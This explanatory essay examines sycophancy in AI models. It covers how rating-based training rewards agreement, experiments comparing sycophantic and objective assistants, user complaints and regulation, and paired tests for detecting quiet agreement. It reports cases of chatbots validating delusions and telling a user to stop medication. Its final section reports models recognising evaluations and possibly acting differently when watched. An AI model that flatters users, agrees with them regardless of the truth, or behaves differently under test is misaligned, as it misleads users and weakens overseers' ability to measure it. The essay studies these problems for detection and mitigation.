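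OpenAI thinks its update went wrong in roughly this way. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed.

Agreement can earn a good rating because users can only mark down faults they notice. If the driverless-car sceptic doesn't notice that the flat reply leaves out the benefits, she won't mark it down for that. She may well rate the balanced reply lower, since half of it argues against her. Users who find a gushing reply embarrassing could mark it down. Training on their ratings might then remove the compliments and leave the agreement, although GPT-4o's training removed neither.

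Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose people choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. A preference model that learns this will score agreement slightly higher, and training an assistant to maximize that score pushes it toward agreeing every time. In practice, the result is rarely that extreme, because replies differ in many other ways and developers use other signals too.

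### What people preferred in the training data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, provided early evidence of such a preference. They studied part of an Anthropic dataset in which people had compared two responses and chosen the more helpful one. They described each pair by 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose.

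The dataset also favoured truthful responses. But *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people and preference models both chose convincingly written sycophantic responses over correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Good writing presumably made the errors harder to see.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this finding. It covers three datasets, including the one from Anthropic and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. The analysis accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest preferences for validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that preferred responses in four datasets were only slightly more sycophantic.

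People who rate responses reward agreement more in some subjects and datasets than in others, and some of the agreement they reward isn't flattery, because the user is right. A developer can't tell from a thumbs-up alone which case it was. A preference model might learn to agree when the user is right, or it might learn the simpler rule of always agreeing.

### Choosing an assistant by satisfaction

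Naveed and Fain tested four versions of the same assistant, so their results can show which one a team would ship if it went by user satisfaction. All four ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their instructions. The ordinary version had no special instructions. The objective version had to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told never to say that the user was wrong.

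Naveed and Fain measured accuracy with 3,160 test conversations in which a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong or alternative answer. They also gave the assistants 12,032 general-knowledge questions without pressure. The 200 people who discussed policies then rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The satisfaction column compares each version with the objective one, adjusted for the topic and for participants' initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with it.

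| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The team would ship the ordinary version because it had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41 against 3.76 for the objective version, and the highest average trust. But under pressure, it ended up with more than twice as many wrong answers as the objective version. The versions had nearly identical scores on general knowledge, so the team would be choosing an assistant that was about as knowledgeable but abandoned correct answers more readily.

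Judging by satisfaction, the team would also have had little reason to reject the hard-sycophantic version. Its accuracy under pressure was about 51 points lower than the ordinary version's, but its satisfaction was only 0.12 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It changed its answer within the first two turns in 86% of the test conversations, compared with 29% for the objective version.

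Users rated the hard-sycophantic version no higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary version was already agreeable enough to get most of the benefit. When a user said "I really like" a piece of work, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference, slightly more often than the hard-sycophantic version's, compared with 65.2% for the objective version. Average satisfaction was also 4.41 out of 5, which leaves little room for a more flattering assistant to score higher. These results suggest that a company trying to raise user satisfaction has no incentive to make its assistant more sycophantic than usual, but that ratings would discourage it from making the assistant less so.

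The objective version's manner may also have lowered its ratings, since its instructions were to skip unnecessary praise, push back directly, keep its answers short and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked. A friendlier objective assistant might close some of the gap, but Naveed and Fain didn't test one.

Accuracy and satisfaction were also measured on different tasks. The policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, had no agreed right answer, so participants never saw their assistant abandon a correct answer. If they had, they might have rated it much lower. The questionnaire asked whether the assistant had considered several perspectives fairly, which is closer to asking whether people noticed one-sidedness, but the reported comparisons cover only respect, trust and satisfaction.

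Bo's experiment measured both results and ratings on the same task. Her students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, although the one that corrected them had helped them far more. The sample was small, but the result supports the suspicion that people can be about as pleased with an unhelpful assistant as with a helpful one.

### When agreement made no visible difference

In their other experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a draft, got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, and revised the email themselves. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or last.

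Emails improved by an average of 0.30 points. The gains ranged from 0.24 points with the hard-sycophantic version to 0.34 with the objective one, but final quality didn't differ reliably once the researchers accounted for the first drafts (p = .96). People did respond differently to the feedback, adding about 15 words to their emails with the objective version and 7 with the soft-sycophantic one.

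A sycophantic assistant may do little damage when the job is easy. Nearly two-thirds of the participants rated their written English as advanced, and an email about headphones leaves little room for serious error. All four versions also had instructions to point out missing requirements and problems with grammar and organisation, which may have limited how lenient any of them could be with a poor draft. The reported results include no satisfaction ratings, so they can't show whether people would have preferred an assistant that praised their emails to one that got them to write more.

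### Ratings from real conversations

In ordinary use, most of the evidence comes from people who choose to rate an assistant, whereas people in experiments do so because a researcher asks them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 work on preference data, was then at Anthropic.

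The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as a user ending up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. Language models classified the conversations. Some had only the potential for harm, for example because the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them, judged the user's partner or wrote a personal message for the user to send. Others contained signs that harm had occurred.

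Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, users who appeared to have adopted a false belief also gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values gave far fewer.

The low ratings partly result from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a distorted judgement or action by the user's regret, as when someone who had sent a message written by Claude said "it wasn't me". A person who says that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Someone who has come to believe something false usually doesn't regret it, because the belief still seems true. This contrast fits the idea that ratings reflect harm only after the user has noticed it.

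Users may have liked these conversations for reasons other than Claude's agreement. People who ask about their marriage or their fears may rate any reply more generously than people who need help with a broken spreadsheet. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in every subject area, which makes this explanation less likely, but they couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more independent reply. Users also rated whole conversations, so they might have liked the first half and barely thought about the part that did the harm.

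Some of the replies that validated persecution stories were emphatic rather than quiet, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users don't seem to have treated the emphasis as a warning, although the published ratings don't separate emphatic replies from restrained ones. The study also covers much more than sycophancy, since a user can hand over a decision to an assistant without expressing an opinion for it to agree with.

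The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. Flagged conversations became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though they stayed below 10% of the total. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or the group of users who give ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about them should also decline, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. A developer's approval scores could therefore rise without any improvement in how its assistant handles a particular conversation.

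### From users' approval to a model's rewards

Developers don't have to train a model directly on users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best response from samples of different sizes. The larger the sample, the more the preference model influences the result.

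Disempowering responses didn't become substantially more or less common as the samples grew. They should have become more common if the preference model favoured them as strongly as users' ratings might suggest. On these prompts, the preference model therefore didn't add much to the problem, but it didn't correct it either. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke bad replies, so this test can't be used to estimate how often the preference model would favour such replies in ordinary use.

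This result also suggests why GPT-4o could change so suddenly. Other training signals can offset users' preference for agreement, and a company may not realise how much they do until it adds a signal that outweighs them.

### Asking later, and asking other people

Low ratings still help developers, but mostly with faults that users can see. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and users are well placed to report a reply that ignored their question or code that won't run. They sometimes penalise excess too, as Rehani's readers did when they gave obsequious chatbots lower ratings for trust.

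Asking users for ratings later could reveal more faults. A user who thanks Claude for drafting a message on Monday may by Friday regret sending it, and only a later rating would reflect that. Delayed ratings work best when users can see the consequences of the advice and connect them to the assistant. A user may learn that a message upset her friend, but she is much less likely to learn that an assistant left out half the evidence on driverless cars.

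Long-term satisfaction can also be misleading. Ibrahim and colleagues had people hold 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They found that sycophantic AI made interacting with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. A company that asked users only about its chatbot would miss this. It might even see satisfaction rise, since an assistant that always understands could seem better as friendships start to feel like more work.

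Measuring outcomes avoids some of these problems, because whether a program works doesn't depend on what its author thinks of the assistant. Outcomes are less useful for opinions and quarrels, where people disagree about what a good outcome would be. An outcome measure can also fail to distinguish assistants that behave quite differently, as it did in the email experiment.

Another option is to ask people with opposing views to rate the same reply. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) did this with AI answers to political questions. People gave the highest approval to answers written from their own side's viewpoint, while a balanced answer averaged above 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 with both sides. The pattern was much the same when people rated fairness or whether the answer included their view, and their trust in the AI closely followed their approval. Asking "Was it fair?"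 instead of "Did you like this answer?" would therefore probably not help much if each user still rated only the answers written for her.

Suppose people rate a reply that takes their side 0.8, a reply that takes the other side 0.4, and a balanced reply 0.6. If the public is evenly divided, an assistant that always takes one side averages 0.6, the same as a balanced assistant, but the gap between the two groups' ratings reveals its bias. An assistant that agrees with each user scores higher than both, with 0.8 from everyone and no gap. To detect this, the developer would have to show each group the replies written for the other, and the assistant's average would then fall to 0.4.

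## What user complaints catch, and checks that do not need them

Developers hear from users who are annoyed enough to complain. After the GPT-4o update, users' complaints helped expose a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But users complain only after they notice the agreement, attribute it to the assistant's tendency to agree, and discount it, and some drop out at each step.

### An invented example

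Suppose an assistant flatters users in 100,000 conversations without changing its position, and quietly agrees with them in another 100,000. The table shows both groups at each of the four steps. The figures are made up, except for the share of users who notice quiet agreement, which is set to the 29% of Bo's novices who named a difference related to sycophancy.

| Users who | Flattering conversations | Quietly agreeing conversations |
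|---|---|---|
| had the conversation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| noticed the behaviour | 84,000 | 29,000 |
| thought the assistant was trying to please them | 42,000 | 14,500 |
| gave its words less weight | 16,800 | 5,800 |
| complained | 840 | 290 |

Users who notice flattery and users who notice quiet agreement complain at the same rate. In both groups, half put the behaviour down to a wish to please, 40% of those discount it, and 5% of those complain. Flattery draws almost three times as many complaints only because more users notice it.

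The developer receives 1,130 complaints, trains the assistant to stop gushing and changes nothing else. Complaints fall by 74%, to 290, but the assistant still quietly agrees in 100,000 conversations. The developer may well believe from the drop in complaints that it has dealt with sycophancy.

If the assistant had also been agreeing with the users it flattered, removing the compliments would leave only quiet agreement in those conversations, and complaints about them would fall from 840 to 290. Total complaints would fall by about half, to 580, even though the assistant would still be shifting towards the user in all 200,000 conversations.

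Estimating the number of conversations from complaints is no more reliable. If the developer assumed that users notice both behaviours equally often, it would infer from 290 complaints that there were about 34,500 quietly agreeing conversations, roughly a third of the real number.

The later steps probably also differ between the two behaviours. A user who notices quiet agreement may credit her own arguments for it, as one of Sun and Wang's users did, which would widen the gap. But a user who catches an assistant changing its position may be angrier than one who receives a silly compliment, and more likely to complain.

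### Faults that buyers cannot see

Economists have studied a similar problem with ordinary purchases. A shopper can judge the colour of a coat before buying it and the taste of tinned fish after opening the tin. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third kind of quality, which a buyer can't judge even after using the product. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased, so he can't tell from his recovery whether he needed the operation. Economists now call such products and services credence goods.

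A user can find out whether an assistant's code works by running it, and she can form some opinion of a compliment by reading it. But she can't tell from using a reply whether the assistant would have told her the same thing if she had held the opposite view. This is a credence quality, and she could follow the assistant's advice on driverless cars for years without finding out.

Patients can protect themselves by asking a second doctor, but this takes time and money, while a second conversation with an assistant takes almost none of either.

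Many buyers say nothing even when they notice a fault. Arthur Best and Alan Andreasen surveyed more than 2,400 American households for *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (1977). People complained about fewer than half of the problems they noticed, and took very few to a third party such as a government agency. They were more likely to complain about obvious defects, such as a broken part, than about problems that required judgement. The survey could count only problems that buyers noticed, so it left out the unnecessary appendix operations.

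### What people tell regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, collects complaints in its Consumer Sentinel database. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that the database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies. The FTC doesn't respond to each complaint, but uses them to spot trends and decide what to investigate. FedScoop could not verify the complaints.

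Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes a separate request for a year of complaints about ChatGPT, which returned 93. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly one complaint for every 7.5 million users. This is too few to estimate how common any fault is.

Most of the complaints that FedScoop (2025) published concern billing, lost access, privacy or scams, including many fake cryptocurrencies using the name of Elon Musk's company xAI. In one complaint, an inventor seeking compensation from xAI objected to praise. Among many other grievances, the inventor said that the company's chatbot, Grok, had called a project Nobel-worthy, and described this as a lie that put a grant application at risk.

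None of the legible entries objects to plain agreement, though the published file cuts many of them short. In the closest one, a user accuses ChatGPT of reinforcing "pre-existing biases" and giving users a false sense of understanding. But the example is an ominous answer ChatGPT gave when asked what important thing the user would never know, and the user had expressed no opinion for it to agree with.

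Several people may have complained with the help of a sycophantic assistant. One told the FTC that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed" that OpenAI stole their ideas. Another claimed more than $173,000 in penalties that ChatGPT had supposedly acknowledged, and a third reported that Grok had admitted to lying and advised them to complain to regulators. A chatbot ordinarily has no information about what its maker has done with a user's ideas, so one that confesses is most likely going along with the accusation. If so, these users mistook agreement for evidence. A regulator sorting the complaints by subject would file them under intellectual property or fraud rather than sycophancy.

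Other complaints asked for a more agreeable assistant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, several users wrote to the FTC to demand the old model back. One said that GPT-5 had "significantly degraded in empathy", and others described losing an AI partner or companion. Many also had practical reasons, such as having to rewrite their prompts. At least four complaints share a heading and long stretches of text, and one still has "Country" in brackets where the writer's country should be. Organised complaints like these are hard to compare with individual ones, but a developer trying only to reduce complaints would have had a reason to restore the more sycophantic model.

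### Complaints about severe harm

The complaints about mental health come closest to describing sycophancy. In one that Gizmodo published, a user in Washington state had asked ChatGPT to confirm that they were not hallucinating. ChatGPT did so repeatedly over 57 minutes and 71 exchanges, then wrote that its earlier assurances might have been hallucinations. The user complained about both the agreement and its withdrawal, and might never have complained if ChatGPT had kept agreeing.

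A mother in Utah complained on behalf of her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. The record includes no complaint from the son himself. His mother could see what was wrong because she didn't share the beliefs ChatGPT was supporting.

State officials have concentrated on similar cases. In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies to demand safeguards (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They cited deaths, domestic violence, poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis (Attorneys General, 2025). They defined sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through "overly flattering or agreeable responses", which puts praise and agreement in the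 same category.

The letter lists 16 changes that the companies were to commit to by 16 January 2026. One is to "track and categorize complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics". Published figures would be better than scattered records, but under the letter's definition a company could publish a single total. In the invented example, that total would fall by 74% with no change in quiet agreement. There seems to be no public set of complaints that separates praise from agreement, so nobody can yet check whether real complaints follow the same pattern.

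The attorneys general also asked companies to notify users who had received potentially harmful sycophantic outputs. This would help people who hadn't noticed anything, provided the company could detect the outputs itself.

Later laws have mostly dealt with other matters. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that the laws concentrate on telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. New York went further in October 2026 with a law that Popular AI (2026) describes in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*. From 1 January 2027, the law prohibits 12 behaviours towards minors, including "flattery or sycophancy", but it does not define where encouragement becomes flattery. Such a ban would be easier to enforce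 against praise, which an official could find in a transcript, than against quiet agreement.

### Labels and warnings

Complaints would catch more sycophancy if it were easier to notice. Advertising offers a precedent, because websites have to label paid articles that look like news. For *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people one of these articles, varying the wording and position of the label. Only 17 recognised it as advertising. More people recognised it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used vaguer terms, and those who recognised it generally thought less of the article.

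In a second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. About 40% looked at a label above the article, 60% at one below it and 90% at one in the middle. The attorneys general asked for a permanent warning on the screen where users type. Users could easily learn to ignore it, just as most readers did not look at the label above the article.

A label on an advertisement also identifies the item that readers should distrust, which a general warning about chatbots doesn't do. Suppose an assistant shifts towards the user's view in one reply out of five. A user who follows a general warning by discounting all five replies is wrong about four of them. If she instead exempts replies that seem sensible, she may discount the wrong one or none at all.

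Experiments with slanted writing assistants give little reason to expect warnings to help much. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. Their writing and opinions moved towards that side, and most of them thought the suggestions were balanced. People whose existing opinion matched the assistant's were less likely to notice the slant.

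Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings about AI bias in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

These assistants argued for a fixed position whatever the user thought, so they were slanted but not sycophantic. Users also wrote some of the slanted sentences into their own essays, and may have persuaded themselves by doing so. A warning might help more when someone is only reading. But sycophancy should be harder to notice than a fixed slant, because a sycophantic assistant always argues for the user's side, and Jakesch's participants were least likely to notice a slant when the assistant agreed with them.

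More specific prompts may work better, since Enke's reminder about the hidden numbers partly corrected people's estimates. An assistant could similarly show a note beside its answer, such as "A user who favoured driverless cars received a 40% estimate of the danger, and you received 70%." The user would then see the result from the other conversation without having to be suspicious or imagine what the assistant had left out. But the developer would have to run that other conversation to write the note, and could then correct the answer instead.

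### Paired tests

Developers can run that other conversation without involving users. In a paired test about driverless cars, the tester asks the assistant for a probability in each conversation, or has someone score the replies, and then compares the averages.

Each version of the question needs many runs, because a model's answers also vary by chance. Suppose its estimates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten runs of each version, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too large to detect a real difference of 5 points. With 200 runs of each, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the same difference is easy to detect.

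A paired test covers only the questions and opinions the tester thought of. It usually presents the opinion in one bare sentence, but real users reveal their views gradually and may have months of earlier conversations in the assistant's memory. To test how much this matters, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on the same personal disputes with and without material from these conversations, and used another model to judge whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the user.

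Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the conversations themselves increased agreement by 25%. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1. Tests without any history can therefore understate how much some models agree with their regular users, and the size of the error varies by model.

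Conversations that the researchers invented also made some models more agreeable, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the effect may therefore come from having a long conversation rather than from information about the user.

Jain and colleagues also had participants rate political explanations written with and without their history. The history made explanations reflect a participant's views more closely only where the model had inferred those views accurately. GPT-4.1 Mini did so at least roughly for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A user who hasn't mentioned her politics in the current conversation has no reason to suspect this kind of quiet agreement.

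### Both sides of one dispute

A tester can tell the story of a personal quarrel twice, once from each party's point of view, and ask each time whether the narrator was in the wrong. An assistant that clears both narrators may be siding with whoever is talking. Naveed and Fain ran this test on their four versions of an assistant with 1,591 pairs of stories adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. They also had GPT-4o judge whether single replies to more than 8,000 other prompts validated the user and whether they accepted the user's framing of the situation without question.

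| Version | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The two sycophantic versions scored the same on validation in single replies but differed by 22 percentage points on the two-sided test. A reply can affirm a user's feelings and still tell her she was wrong, so a judge who looks only for affirmation will miss whether the reply agreed with her.

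The ordinary assistant cleared both parties in 392 pairs (24.6%), and the objective version, which was told to judge independently, did so in 309. The difference of 83 pairs is too large to put down to chance, and it is better evidence of sycophancy in the ordinary assistant than the 24.6% figure, which includes cases where clearing both parties can be right. In some quarrels neither person behaves badly. Retelling a story from the other side can also change which facts the assistant is given, and it may be right to clear two narrators who have each left out their own worst behaviour.

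An assistant could also do well on this test by blaming every narrator, because it would never clear both parties. It would be no more independent than an assistant that cleared everyone, so testers should also count the pairs in which it blames both parties.

Different tests can rank the same assistants differently. Another of Naveed and Fain's tests measured whether feedback on a piece of work was more positive when the user said "I wrote" it. Among comparisons that showed a difference, it was more positive in 79.5% for the ordinary version and 80.8% for the hard-sycophantic one. Judged by this test alone, the two would seem about equally sycophantic, but the hard-sycophantic version told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault more than twice as often.

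### Models as graders

All these tests produce far more text than people can read, so researchers often have another model grade it. Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 838 conversations and rate how well each of the eight statements in their Social Sycophancy Scale described the chatbot. About half the conversations came from the chatbot that agreed and flattered, and the rest from the one that challenged the user.

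The three graders distinguished the chatbots more sharply than human readers had. Claude gave the agreeable chatbot an average rating of 4.73 out of 5 and the challenging one 2.34, and the other two graders gave similar scores.

But the models also rated the two chatbots much further apart on excitement than human readers did. In the second study, people rated the agreeable chatbot's excitement at 3.93 and the challenging one's at 3.51, a gap of 0.42, while the models' gaps ranged from 1.85 to 2.21. The human readers saw only a small selection of the conversations, which may account for part of this. An overall impression of each chatbot may also have influenced all of the models' ratings. A grader that works like this might score an assistant lower for agreement because its tone is flat, and so miss quiet agreement for much the same reason that people are thought to. Since the agreeable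 chatbot both flattered and agreed, these conversations can't show whether the graders do this.

Rehani and colleagues had each model grade each conversation once, so they couldn't tell how much a grader's scores would change on a second reading. They also don't say whether the three graders agreed about individual conversations. The model versions given in the paper's discussion differ from those given elsewhere in it, which would make the study harder to repeat exactly.

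A grader that reads only one conversation, like a user, has nothing to compare it with. Grading works better in a paired test, where the grader scores the position taken in each reply and the tester compares the scores. The grader doesn't need to know that the test is about sycophancy. It may still have biases, such as favouring whichever reply it reads first. Naveed and Fain guarded against that in their feedback test by having GPT-4o judge every pair twice, once in each order.

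### Checking the work itself

For some tasks, a developer can measure what the user achieved rather than what the assistant said, as Bo and colleagues did with their students' programs. This check catches harmful agreement in any tone. It doesn't show that agreement caused a poor result, so the developer still has to compare assistants that differ in little besides how much they agree with users.

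It can also miss real differences. In Naveed and Fain's email experiment, the confidence intervals include differences in final quality of up to about 0.2 points from the ordinary version, which is large compared with the average improvement of 0.30 points.

### Models that recognise a test

An automated check is useful only if the assistant behaves the same way with testers as with users. The quarrels in these tests come from a public forum, and models may have been trained on the posts and readers' verdicts. A model could also recognise the form of a test, such as a story followed by a request for a one-word verdict, and respond more carefully than it would to a real user.

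Recent system cards, the reports developers publish about new models, show that the second risk is growing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

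Those evaluations covered misbehaviour in general, and many involved elaborate scenarios. Models may find paired tests harder to recognise, because a plain question about driverless cars looks much more like something a user would ask. Testers can make the tests even harder to recognise by taking real conversations and changing only the user's opinion. That requires access to private messages, but people may share them if they keep some control. Jain and colleagues let participants delete anything they didn't want in the study, and only six did, removing 14 queries in total.
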